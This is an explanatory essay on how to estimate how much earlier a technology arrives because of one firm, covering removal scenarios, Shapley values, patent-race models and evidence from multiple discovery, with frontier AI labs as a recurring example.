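# Estimating How Much One Firm Speeds Up a Technology

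## What it means for one firm to speed up a technology

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a field reaches a given milestone because one firm exists or acted as it did. For example, if artificial intelligence would have taken two more years to reach its current level had OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, never existed, then OpenAI has accelerated the field by two years, which is a large effect. An acceleration of zero would mean that the company has made no difference to the field's pace. Historians and economists study such counterfactuals to explain why a technology arrived when it did. They also bear on the argument that joining, founding or keeping open a frontier AI lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its time) changes little because others would do the same work.

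A time shift is a counterfactual acceleration expressed as a length of time, such as weeks or months. To find it, an estimator compares real history with a removal scenario, an alternative history in which the firm never existed, closed on a given date, or released one product later. The time shift depends heavily on replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work if the firm had not. A firm that does brilliant work can still have a time shift near zero if someone else was about to do the same work.

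A famous estimate of this form concerns a whole technology. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how the American economy would have fared without railroads, which most historians then regarded as indispensable to its growth. According to Lance Davis's retrospective review of the book, Fogel's main conclusion was that without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per head of January 1, 1890 by March 31, 1890, a time shift of three months.

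### Why market share, patents and fame are poor guides

Ranking firms by market share would often credit a company that entered long after the product was first sold. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through published historical records. Almost half of the market pioneers, meaning the first firms to sell in a category, failed. The firms that became early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

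A firm's market share can be a poor guide to how much it sped up a technology, as the history of mainframe computers shows. Remington Rand sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953, to the government laboratory at Los Alamos, and dominated the business by 1955. If the milestone is the first commercial mainframe, IBM's absence would not have changed the date. Without Remington Rand, the date would have moved to 1953, assuming that IBM kept to its schedule and no third company stepped in. IBM may well have greatly sped up some other milestone, such as the date by which ordinary businesses had computers, but its market share doesn't establish whether it did.

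Fame is also an unreliable guide to who came first, because the accounts come from surviving firms. In one large business database that researchers had used to study pioneers, 52 percent of firms described themselves as pioneers, including direct competitors in the same category. Golder and Tellis suspect that once the real pioneer has failed, successful firms come to believe they were first.

Patents look more promising than sales data because they at least concern inventions. Clancy's *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* finds serious problems with simple counts. Inventors patent fewer than half of their inventions. Many patents cover little of value, and owners let almost 60 percent of US patents from 1994 lapse rather than pay to renew them. Large firms also care more about patenting. Among companies with annual sales above $1 billion, 69 percent rate patents as somewhat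 or very important, compared with 24 percent of those with sales below $10 million. Clancy still thinks patent data are useful if researchers correct for industry, firm size and year and give more weight to valuable patents. Those corrections make patents a better measure of what a firm invented, but they do not show what would have happened without the firm, because a patent on an idea that a rival would have had a month later looks the same as one on an idea that nobody else would have had for a decade.

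### Choices to make before calculating

An estimator first has to choose how to remove the firm from history, and the options differ more than they seem to. In one scenario, the founders never start the firm, so its future staff work elsewhere from the beginning, its investors put their money into other things, and other companies learn nothing from it. The estimator then has to guess what would have happened over many years, and each year's guesses build on the earlier ones.

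Suppose instead that the firm closes today. Its published ideas remain, along with the people it trained and the markets it opened, so the field loses only what the firm would have done next. Other labs make up some of that loss as staff and money move to them, and the next section calls the share they make up the replacement fraction. Delaying a single product has a still narrower effect. The research continues privately, and only the release's effects on customers, rivals and investors arrive late. The estimates for ChatGPT use this last scenario.

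A firm's time shift can differ greatly between these scenarios. If a firm opened up a field twenty years ago and has since fallen behind, its time shift might be several years in the scenario where it never existed and zero in the one where it closes tomorrow. Both numbers would be right, but only the second is relevant to deciding whether to close the firm. People often make the mistake of using evidence about a firm's founding to argue about a present decision.

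The choice of milestone matters about as much. It can be a product on sale, a capability (a machine that can do some task to a given standard, whoever builds it), or the state of the whole field. Narrow milestones exaggerate the firm's effect. Nobody else would have released exactly the same product, so by that standard every company is irreplaceable, even though several may have been close to the underlying capability. There is no neutral way to decide how broad the milestone should be. Golder and Tellis, who put products in one category when buyers treat them as close substitutes, concede that the boundaries between categories may become clear only in retrospect.

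An estimator must also decide what stays fixed when the firm disappears. Fogel handled this in two ways in the same book. For long-distance farm shipments, Davis notes, Fogel kept the origins and destinations of the goods fixed and assumed that water transport would have become no cheaper, although canal builders would surely have responded to a world without trains. Fogel chose these assumptions because they worked against the book's thesis that railroads mattered little. The conclusion would be safer if it held even when nobody adapted to the absence of railroads. For shorter hauls, Fogel did let people build extra canals and better roads, and this adaptation cut one estimate of the loss from 2.1 percent of national output to 1.0 percent.

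Without the firm, rivals, investors and researchers might have acted differently. Assuming they would have done exactly what they did can bias the estimated time shift in either direction. The estimate is too large if a rival would have stepped in to replace the firm. It is too small if rivals moved as fast as they did only because the firm was ahead of them, since the scenario without the firm then still includes part of its effect. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

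These decisions can change an estimate of the delay from months to years. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute summarizes a newer calculation in which American output in 1890 would have been 25 percent lower without the expanded rail network. Earlier researchers had put the loss at 3.2 or 2.7 percent. The newer calculation includes gains from manufacturers expanding once they have rail access, and much of its total comes from growth in the country's population. At an illustrative growth rate of 4 percent a year, losing 3 percent of output sets an economy back about nine months, and losing 25 percent sets it back about seven years. The estimates cover the same railroads and the same year, and differ mostly in their assumptions about what else would have been different without the railroads.

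### A shift in date or a change in the rate of progress

"Speeding up" a technology can mean that everything happens a bit earlier, or that progress runs faster from now on. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* defines both mathematically, using a curve of the value humanity achieves at each moment. The same algebra applies to a curve of technical capability over time. An "advancement" shifts the whole future curve to the left by a fixed amount d, so the level at time t is the one that would otherwise have come at t + d. A "speed-up" compresses the curve by a factor g, so the level at time t is the one that would otherwise have come at g × t.

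If d is one year, the field is a year ahead after five years and still a year ahead after fifty. If g is 1.1, the field is six months ahead after five years, a year ahead after ten, and five years ahead after fifty. A time shift of six months, quoted without a date, could therefore be either a small permanent shift or the early stage of a much larger one.

A speed-up can also be temporary. Suppose a firm releases a product a year early, but the next advance in the field depends on a chip that will arrive in 2030 whatever the firm does. People get an extra year's use of the product, but by 2030 the field is where it would have been anyway, and later milestones arrive no sooner. Something similar happens when a firm's success brings forward investment that would have come later, so that a period of fast growth is followed by a slower one.

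A change in the rate is a bigger claim and probably needs stronger evidence. Ord points out that if a speed-up is possible, it was likely to happen sooner or later, so whoever causes it now has only made it happen earlier. Farming seems to be an example, since it arose independently in at least five parts of the world. If a company finds a method that makes all research in its field 10 percent faster, and someone else would have found it three years later, then for three years the field gets further ahead of where it would have been. After that the gap stops growing, because the field would have been moving at the faster rate anyway. The permanent time shift is a little over three months.

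Ord also suggests that advancing all of human progress by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive, so even very well-placed efforts seem more likely to gain days than years. By the same reasoning, advancing a single field by a year might take about a year's work by everyone in it. A company can advance its field by more than its share of the work implies if its people are unusually productive or if it changes what others do, but anyone claiming a time shift of several years for one firm should be able to explain which of these happened.

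### How a firm acts on its field

A firm's own inventions are the most visible route, and they count only to the extent that nobody else was close. Most of the other routes run through other people. An effect of one firm's work on the progress of others is a spillover, and spillovers take several forms:

- Published ideas and departing staff carry the firm's knowledge to others. In the theories that Golder and Tellis review, a late entrant can get the pioneer's technology at lower cost and hire more productive workers than the pioneer did. This is bad for the pioneer and good for the pace of the field.
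- Rivals come under pressure and bring forward projects that they had been pursuing slowly. If IBM hurried into mainframes because of the Univac, then removing Remington Rand would have cost more than the two years between the first sales.
- Investors and talented people who would otherwise have gone into something else come into the field because the firm has made it look attractive.

The firm also takes resources from others in the same field, which offsets some of its contribution. It hires researchers who would have worked for a competitor, buys scarce equipment and raises money that another lab would have raised. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of a charity that spends $1 million on mosquito nets. Without the charity, a government agency would have spent $500,000 on the same nets. Instead, the agency spends that money on something half as valuable. The charity's effect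 is therefore $750,000, which is its $1 million minus the $500,000 the agency would have spent on nets, plus $250,000 for the value of what the agency funded instead. A research lab's budget overstates its contribution in the same way.

A firm's net effect on the speed of a technology can be negative. For example, suppose a lab employs 100 researchers, of whom 80 would otherwise have worked elsewhere in the field and 20 in other professions. A researcher at an ordinary lab, which publishes its results, adds one unit a year to the field's progress. This lab is secretive, so only 0.7 units per researcher reach the field. The field gets 70 units a year from these people with the lab and would get 80 without it, so the lab slows the field even if it is rich, admired and has made real discoveries. These figures are invented, and for most successful firms the new money and people they bring in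 probably outweigh the diversion of researchers from other labs. But a positive effect has to be established, and the firm's achievements alone are not enough to establish it.

### When another lab would have done it anyway

The hardest conceptual problem arises when two firms each do enough to produce the same advance alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* uses the example of two rocks that hit a window at the same moment, either of which would have shattered it alone.

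Suppose labs A and B would each deliver a certain advance this January, with or without the other, while the rest of the field would need until next January. If only one lab is removed, the other still delivers on time, so the time shift for each lab alone is zero. If both are removed, the time shift is 12 months.

These figures do not conflict, because they measure the effects of different decisions. If A's managers are deciding whether to close and B will carry on regardless, their decision has zero effect on the arrival date. If a regulator could stop both labs, the effect of that decision is 12 months. A can still be a cause of the advance even though its managers' decision would not change the date. Schaffer argues that each rock is a cause of the broken window, and by the same reasoning each lab is a cause of the early arrival.

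In practice B is never certain to deliver. If there is an 80 percent chance that B would have managed it in January without A, and otherwise the field waits the full year, removing A causes an expected delay of 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 months. Firms are replaceable to different degrees, so an estimate of exactly zero delay is suspect.

Some people want a figure that divides the 12 months between the labs. The standard tool is the Shapley value, which, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, explains, is an evaluation in advance of a player's prospects in a game with several players. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. To compute it, let the participants arrive one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. With two labs there are two orders. If A arrives first it adds 12 months, and if it arrives second it adds nothing:

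Shapley value of A = ½ × (12 − 0) + ½ × (12 − 12) = 6 months

By symmetry, B also gets 6. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists the method's axioms. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable participants must get equal shares, and a participant's share in two games added together must equal the sum of their shares in each. Only one formula satisfies all the axioms, which is much of the method's appeal.

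The table gives three versions of the example. In the first, B is as good as A. In the second, B is a slower substitute that would have gained only 4 months by itself. In the third, B is a partner without which A can do nothing.

| Situation | Gain with A alone | Gain with B alone | Gain with both | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
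| Either lab is enough | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B is a slower substitute | 12 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Both labs are necessary | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

All figures are in months. The labs together gain 12 each time, and the Shapley values always add up to 12, while the delays from removing each lab add up to 0, 8 and 24. This is an advantage of Shapley values for assigning credit or blame. Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Removing either changes nothing, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither deserves credit. Similarly, if ten people each replicate and release GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the first release does all the damage, each can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them. The Shapley value for each person is a tenth of the damage.

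Sempere goes further and recommends the Shapley value as a guide to action. Suppose that twenty people can either join one project, which is worth 100 and fails if anyone is missing, or each do something worth 10 alone. Everyone in the joint project has a counterfactual impact of 100, because it would fail without them, so people who maximize counterfactual impact will all join and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so people who maximize Shapley value will work alone and produce 200 in total. This is a fair criticism of people who add up or compare their counterfactual impacts carelessly. But people who could talk to one another would find the better plan by comparing the two totals, without dividing the credit for either.

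The Shapley value can badly mislead a single decision-maker. In the example of the two labs, if B is already committed, A can work on the same advance, for a Shapley value of 6 months, or on a different problem that nobody else would solve, which would bring the field forward by 3 months. If A chooses the option with the larger Shapley value, the field gains 12 months instead of 15. Defenders reply that this misapplies the method, because B's choice is settled, which makes B part of the background and A the only participant. That seems right, but with one participant, as Sempere notes, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact, the measure it was meant to replace.

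The result also depends on who counts as a participant. In one of Sempere's examples, a small charity sends out vaccination reminders and an Indian state government does the rest. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if the same government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. To calculate an AI lab's Shapley value, one would have to decide whether its chip supplier, cloud provider and main investors are participants too, and there is no obvious right answer.

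The removal comparison is therefore the right way to estimate how much one firm speeds up a technology, while the Shapley value is a way to assign credit. Nobody could take an action that would produce the 6-month effect in the example, because closing one lab causes no delay and closing both causes a delay of 12 months. In the bottom row of the table, A's Shapley value is again 6 months, but closing A would delay the technology by 12 months.

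The argument that "the other lab would do it anyway" is dangerous when both labs rely on it, and the Shapley value takes this into account. The philosopher Derek Parfit once held that cases like this force people to consider the effects of what they do together, but *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), a rough draft, defends the view that we never need to appeal to those effects. Even on that view, A's managers have to ask whether B's plans are independent of theirs. If B is continuing only because A is, closing A might stop both labs, and the effect of closing A could then be as much as 12 months instead of zero.

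## Calculating the delay with a race model

Economists often model competition to invent as a race, and the same model gives a first estimate of a firm's time shift. Each firm has a constant chance per year of making a particular advance, however long it has been trying. The firms work independently, and the advance arrives as soon as one succeeds. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) analyzed a race like this in which firms can raise their chance of success by investing more.

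The firms' chances add up. If firm i makes the advance at a rate of λᵢ per year, the field's total rate Λ is the sum of all the firms' rates, and:

- Expected wait for the advance = 1/Λ
- Probability that firm i gets there first = λᵢ/Λ
- Expected delay from removing firm i = 1/(Λ − λᵢ) − 1/Λ

Suppose five firms each have a rate of 0.2 a year. (This gives each firm an 18 percent chance of succeeding within a year, rather than 20, because the rate applies only until the firm succeeds.) The rates add up to 1, so the expected wait is 1 year. Without one of the firms, the total falls to 0.8 and the expected wait rises to 1/0.8, or 1.25 years. The firm's time shift is therefore 3 months.

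Removing a firm with a share s of the total rate lengthens the average wait by a proportion s/(1 − s), so losing a fifth of the total rate lengthens it by a quarter. The delay in months also depends on how hard the advance is. Removing a firm with a one-fifth share causes a delay of 3 months if the five firms would need 1 year on average, and a delay of a year if they would need 4.

### Replacement and spillovers

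The 3-month figure assumes that the firm's researchers and money leave the field with it. Usually rivals would have hired some of the researchers and received some of the money. The replacement fraction is the share of the removed firm's research effort that its staff and money would have supplied elsewhere in the field. If it is one half, the other firms gain 0.1 a year, so their combined rate is 0.9 a year instead of 0.8. The expected wait is then 1.11 years, and the delay is about 1.3 months.

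Spillovers work in the other direction. The four rivals achieve their combined rate of 0.8 in a world where they can read the firm's papers and hire its former staff. Suppose they would have managed only 0.7 without this help. With half of the firm's effort re-employed, the total in the removal scenario is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the delay is 3 months again. Writing ρ for the replacement fraction and σ for the part of the rivals' rate that depends on the firm's spillovers, the formula becomes:

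Expected delay = 1/(Λ − (1 − ρ)λᵢ − σ) − 1/Λ

The two corrections cancel here only because the example makes them the same size. Correcting for replacement alone would give 1.3 months, and correcting for spillovers alone would give 5.1. In this case, making only one correction gives a worse estimate than making neither.

The replacement fraction is hard to measure, and it depends on the removal scenario. The previous section described a lab with 100 researchers, 80 of whom would otherwise have worked elsewhere in the field. If nobody had founded that lab, the replacement fraction would be about 0.8, and a lab with a fifth of the total rate would have a time shift of only half a month. If the lab closes suddenly, its staff need time to find jobs and learn their new employers' systems, so the fraction probably starts near zero and rises over a year or two. The fraction also depends on which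 input is scarce. If every lab is short of chips, rivals will buy the closed lab's chips almost at once, whereas its investors may take their money to another industry.

### Why hindsight gives a larger figure

People usually ask about a firm's effect after it has done something impressive. Suppose one of the five firms has just made the advance. In this model the other four are no closer to success than when they started, because a constant rate means that past work doesn't raise a firm's chance of succeeding from now on. Their total rate is 0.8 per year, so without the winner the expected wait would be another 1.25 years, or 15 months, which is five times the earlier figure of 3 months.

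Both figures are correct. The firm wins only one race in five, and when another firm wins, removing this one changes nothing, because the winner would have succeeded on the same day. The average effect is therefore 1/5 × 15 months, which is 3 months again. The two calculations also agree with replacement. If half of the firm's effort would have gone elsewhere, the work behind a win has a 50% chance of producing the advance elsewhere at the same time. The expected further wait after a win is then half of 1.11 years, or 6.7 months, and the average effect is a fifth of that, or 1.3 months.

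The hindsight figure measures how much sooner a particular advance came because of the firm that made it. The smaller figure is the right one for a decision made before anyone knows who will win, such as whether to found a lab. Suppose a firm made two of its field's last ten advances. It brought each of those two forward by an expected 15 months and made no difference to the other eight, so its average effect per advance is 3 months. An account that covers only the firm's successes leaves out those eight races.

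The table shows both figures for firms of different sizes, assuming the expected wait for the advance is one year. Delays are in months.

| Firm's share of the total rate | Delay expected in advance | Same, with half of its effort re-employed | Further wait without the firm, once it has won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.6 |
| 20% | 3 | 1.3 | 15 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| 80% | 48 | 8 | 60 |

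The last column assumes no replacement. In hindsight, a winning firm with 5 percent of the total rate looks almost as important as a winning firm with 20 percent. The larger firm matters more mostly because it wins more often.

The delay can differ widely from these averages. If four rivals have a combined rate of 0.8 advances a year, there is an even chance that one of them would have made the advance within about 10 months of the winner, and a one-in-ten chance that they would have taken nearly 3 years or longer. The rivals' combined rate is the rediscovery rate, which researchers have estimated from records of multiple discovery.

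### How rivals respond

The calculation so far assumes that the remaining four firms don't change their research effort. Much of the economic literature on patent races is about why they would. In Loury's model, firms pay for their research at the outset. With more rivals, each firm has a smaller chance of winning the prize and invests less, although the advance still comes sooner because more firms are trying. Removing one of the five would therefore lead the other four to invest more, but not enough to make up for the lost firm, so the delay would be between zero and 3 months.

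In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) assume instead that firms pay for research as it proceeds and stop when one of them wins. An extra rival then lowers a firm's expected costs as well as its expected reward, and each firm works harder, the reverse of Loury's result. Losing a rival makes the remaining firms work less hard, so the delay is longer than 3 months. Lee and Wilde's assumption seems more realistic for research salaries, while Loury's is closer to the situation of a lab that has signed a long contract for computing power.

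Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms change their effort as the race goes on, and derived a formula that gives the size of the response. If the winner gets a perfect patent and the race has no deadline, each of n firms puts in effort proportional to (n − 1)/(2n − 1). Going from five firms to four lowers this from 4/9 to 3/7, a cut of 3.6 percent. The four firms' total is then 0.77 instead of 0.8, and the delay is about 3.6 months. The response matters more in a small field. With three equal firms and an expected wait of a year, the simple model gives a delay of 6 months for losing one of them. Reinganum's formula has the other two cut their effort by a sixth, which raises the delay to 9.6 months. (These calculations leave out a gradual rise in effort over time, which the formula also includes.)

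If imitators can also profit from the advance, rivals may respond in the opposite direction. Reinganum gives an example in which the winner and its imitators earn the same amount. Each firm then tries less hard as the number of firms grows, so removing one would make the rest try harder. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, Gilbert (2006) warns that results from races with constant rates don't generalize to other plausible kinds of research. Theory alone therefore can't determine whether rivals will try harder or less hard, and estimates for real firms, such as the chipmakers Intel and AMD, require market data.

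In at least one famous case, a new rival seems to have sped up an existing one. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) describes how Celera Genomics set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace during 1999. Celera had a draft in 2000. If both target dates were realistic, Celera brought the public project forward by two years, in addition to anything it achieved itself. But target dates are weak evidence of what would have happened without Celera, since a project can finish early for other reasons.

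*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long competing AI labs would take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Three labs take 18 months and two take 27.7, so removing one lab causes a delay of almost 10 months. The entire delay comes from how the remaining labs respond. Each lab in the model has its own computing power and arrival date. Labs hold back somewhat because they fear a catastrophe that would ruin all of them, and they hold back more when they have fewer rivals.

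This result depends heavily on how the lab leaves the race. If the third lab stays in business but almost stops its research, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50 to 35 percent, which delays them by about 2 months under Gan's formula. Much of the difference comes from assuming that two labs create as much total danger as three would at the same research share. Each of the two is then responsible for half of the danger and has more reason to be careful. The calibration also sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 75 percent, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. The 10-month figure is therefore better read as an illustration of how large the response could be than as a forecast. In the same model, going from five labs to four causes no delay, because the labs in both cases already devote as much computing power to research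 as the model allows.

New firms may also enter. In a version of Loury's model where small research programs are inefficient, firms join the race until the expected profit from joining is zero. Removing one firm then makes room for another, which fully replaces it in the long run. This is probably the best theoretical argument that a single firm makes no difference. It assumes that equally capable firms are waiting to enter, and the model leaves out the time they need to raise money and hire staff. If that takes two years, the field could lose a good deal of progress before the replacement arrives.

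### Chains of advances and critical paths

A technology usually develops through a series of advances. Suppose that everyone learns of each advance as soon as someone makes it, and that all the firms then start on the next one together. Four advances would take the five firms an expected 4 years, and four firms an expected 5 years. The delay grows by 3 months with each advance, so it reflects a change in the rate of progress, which Ord calls a speed-up. If a new firm replaces the missing one after two years, the delay stops growing at about 5 months.

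We could learn very little about this delay from a single history, because the time needed for four advances has a standard deviation of 2 years even with all five firms at work, twice the 12-month delay. A field that lost a firm could easily progress faster, by chance, than one that kept all five.

Some milestones require more than one firm to succeed. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) models firms that can put similar innovations to use without driving one another out of the market, and buyers in such a market may care most about when they will have a choice of suppliers. If firms keep their methods to themselves, the expected time to the second success is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 years with five firms and 1.25 + 1.67 = 2.92 years with four. Losing one firm therefore delays the second success by 8 months, compared with 3 months for the first.

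Adding up delays works only if each advance has to wait for the one before. Often different parts of a technology develop side by side, and the slowest part sets the date. Project managers call the sequence of tasks that determines the finishing date the critical path. Suppose a new kind of AI system needs an algorithm and a chip, and the chip will be ready in January 2030. With a certain firm, the algorithm arrives in January 2028. Without the firm it arrives in January 2029. The firm has brought the algorithm forward by a year and the system by nothing, because in both cases the algorithm waits for the chip. If the algorithm would otherwise have arrived in July 2030, the firm has brought it forward by two and a half years but the system by only 6 months. In general:

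Delay to the system = (later of the two dates without the firm) − (later of the two dates with it)

In practice nobody knows exactly when the algorithm will arrive, so losing one firm causes some expected delay even when the chips look like the bottleneck. Suppose five firms are racing to find the algorithm and the chips will be ready in exactly 2 years. The expected wait for the algorithm is 1 year, but the firms have a 14 percent chance of still looking for it when the chips arrive. Without one of the firms, that chance rises to 20 percent and the search tends to last longer. The expected delay to the system is 1.4 months, about half the expected delay to the algorithm.

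A bottleneck can also be partial. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its computing power spent on research takes 22.1 months instead of 18, an increase of less than a quarter. The lab's computing power doubles every six months regardless, so if it falls behind, it has more computing power for the work that remains. If AI progress depends on chips in this way, removing a company that develops algorithms may matter much less than its share of published breakthroughs suggests. Removing it would matter more if its orders had paid for the chip factories, because the chips themselves would then arrive later.

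### Testing the assumptions

Firms are rarely independent, because they tend to try the same things. The article *The road not taken* models firms that choose among several research approaches, only one of which will work. The approaches all look equally promising, so the firms have an incentive to choose the cheapest. Suppose that two of the five firms follow the same approach and would succeed on the same day. The field then has four separate chances of success instead of five, for a total of 0.8 and an expected wait of 1.25 years. Removing one of the matching pair causes no delay, while removing any of the other three lowers the total to 0.6 and causes a delay of 5 months. A firm with an unusual approach can therefore speed up a technology much more than a rival of the same size.

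Firms' success can also depend on the same outside events. If half of the total rate comes from developments that would let any firm in the race succeed, such as a better chip or a new public dataset, the five firms' own efforts contribute only 0.1 each. Removing one firm then delays the technology by 1.3 months instead of 3.

The assumption of constant rates is convenient but often wrong, because a firm that has worked on a problem for ten years is usually closer to solving it than one that started yesterday. Suppose instead that each firm must complete two steps in secret, at a rate of 0.7 a year for each step. The first of five firms still finishes in about a year on average. With four firms, this takes about 1.15 years, so the delay is 1.8 months instead of 3. The hindsight figure falls from 15 months to about 9, because some rivals have already completed one step when the winner finishes.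 Doraszelski finds that a firm that is behind will eventually work harder than the leader if past research raises its chance of success, which would help it catch up even faster. In other models of races with several stages, followers invest less and fall further behind.

Uncertainty about the rates raises the estimated delay. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein 2020) studies two firms that don't know whether a new research method is any good, and someone estimating a delay is often in the same position. Suppose the five firms' total rate is equally likely to be 1.6 a year, because the advance is easy, or 0.4, because it is hard. The average is still 1. Removing a firm takes away a fifth of the total in either case. The delay is 1.9 months in the easy case and 7.5 months in the hard case, which averages 4.7 months. Putting the average rate into the formula gives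 3 months, which is too low. An estimator should instead calculate the delay for each plausible rate and then average the delays. The median or the range is also worth reporting, since a small chance that nobody else would have succeeded for decades can dominate the average.

Unequal firms are easier to handle, at least if the estimator knows their rates. If one firm has a rate of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, removing the large firm causes a delay of 18 months and removing a small one causes a delay of 1.3 months. A firm's share may also differ from one advance to the next, and removing a specialist causes slightly more delay than its average share implies. For example, a firm that supplies 40 percent of the total rate for half of all advances, and nothing for the others, has an average share of 20 percent. Removing it causes an average delay of 4 months, compared with 3 months for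 a firm that supplies 20 percent for every advance.

The calculation can greatly overstate the delay when one firm has scared off the others. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues describe a race that is profitable for one firm but not for two. If the second firm can never get ahead of the first in research experience, even a tiny head start for the first makes the second drop out. An observer then sees a single firm doing all the research, and the formula gives an infinite delay for removing it. Without the first firm, the second would have stayed in the race and done the same research, so the true delay is only the length of the head start.

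Finally, the total money and talent in a field may depend on the firm. If all the labs draw on a fixed pool and use it equally well, the replacement fraction is 1 and removing one lab causes no delay. If investors instead put more money into the firm's rivals because of its success, raising their rates by 10 percent, then without the firm the rivals' total rate would have been 0.73 instead of 0.8, and the delay would be 4.5 months. Extra effort may also bring diminishing returns. In Gan's model, quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of research. If a whole field followed the same rule, losing a fifth of its effort would slow it by only about 11 percent, and the delay in the worked example would be 1.4 months.

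## Using evidence on multiple discovery

Applying the race model to a real firm requires knowing the rediscovery rate, which is hard to observe. As Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?*, once a discovery is public, the people who could have made it usually hear about it and work on something else.

For a while, though, a second team can finish the same work without having heard of the first. The result is a multiple discovery: two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. If this often happens within a short period, someone else would probably have made a typical discovery fairly soon. Suppose that a fraction f of discoveries get a second discoverer within w years of the first. If the chance stays constant over time, then without the original discoverer:

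Probability that a discovery is still missing after T years = (1 − f)^(T/w)

If 10 percent of discoveries get a second discoverer within a year, a discovery that loses its original discoverer has a 90 percent chance of still being missing after one year and 81 percent after two. Most of the difficulty is in finding f and w.

### Why lists of cases give no frequency

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers, for example, discovered sunspots in 1611. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Is Science Inevitable?* that the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases by 1961, and that the psychologist Dean Simonton later found 1,434 after a decade of manual searching. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) counts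 Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among the many people who independently noticed that multiple discoveries are common.

*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that the ones made only once are what needs explaining. Some of the best evidence for this comes from work that stayed hidden. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists later made them again. These cases are close to a removal scenario because the later scientists worked without Cavendish's results. But they show only that others eventually made the same discoveries, and the delay could have been decades.

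A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Simonton's 1,434 cases from 1350 to 1990 could be most of the important discoveries of that time or a small minority. The lists also set no limit on the time between discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years apart.

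Another gap in the evidence, which Merton pointed out, is that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can tell how many searchers it takes to make success likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of groups working on a problem to avoid duplication, a discovery that had looked inevitable might not happen, at least for a while. The warning is relevant here because removing a firm also cuts the number of searchers.

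In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the legal scholar Lemley makes the much stronger claim that two or more independent teams invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Lemley supports this with detailed histories. At least eight people developed steamboats, others were experimenting with steam engines along similar lines to James Watt, and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell. Lemley attributes this pattern partly to new consumer demand and cheaper components, which reach many inventors at once. If batteries suddenly became much cheaper and longer-lasting, for example, many people would think of making portable versions of devices that had needed a wall socket. Lemley adds that inventors draw on the same knowledge and that physics allows only certain designs to work.

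The explanation is convincing, but the evidence that lone inventors are rare is weaker. It comes partly from the same lists of cases, which can't show how rare lone inventors are. Lemley also reports that between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. This suggests that when two companies have overlapping technology, copying is seldom the reason. It doesn't measure how many inventions have an independent rival, since most patents never lead to a lawsuit.

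### What chance alone would produce

In 1979 Simonton argued that chance alone would produce many multiple discoveries, so their existence doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose 1,000 ideas are ready for discovery, each has one discoverer on average, and the discoverers work independently. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events, then predicts that 368 ideas will have no discoverer, 368 will have one, 184 will have two, and 80 will have three or more.

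Researchers in this imaginary field missed more than a third of the ideas available to them, and 58 percent of the discoveries they made depended on a single person. A historian would find that the other 42 percent were multiples, and might well conclude, wrongly, that progress was inevitable.

Li and colleagues compared the Poisson prediction with four collections of multiples, including Merton's and Simonton's. In all four, ideas with many discoverers were more common than predicted. The most likely reason is that some ideas attract far more searchers than others. If so, an average rediscovery rate will be wrong for most individual ideas. Li and colleagues still agree with Merton that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but they can't establish this from their data, because the collections contain only ideas that somebody found.

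One of the four collections also has a technical problem. Li and colleagues built it using the disruption index, a score that is high when later papers cite a work without citing the older research behind it. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index can fail badly for multiples. Two teams announced the discovery of the J/ψ particle on the same day in 1974, and their papers cited each other. Those citations alone moved one of the papers from the top 1 percent of scores to the very bottom. A search for papers with high scores would therefore miss some of the clearest multiples.

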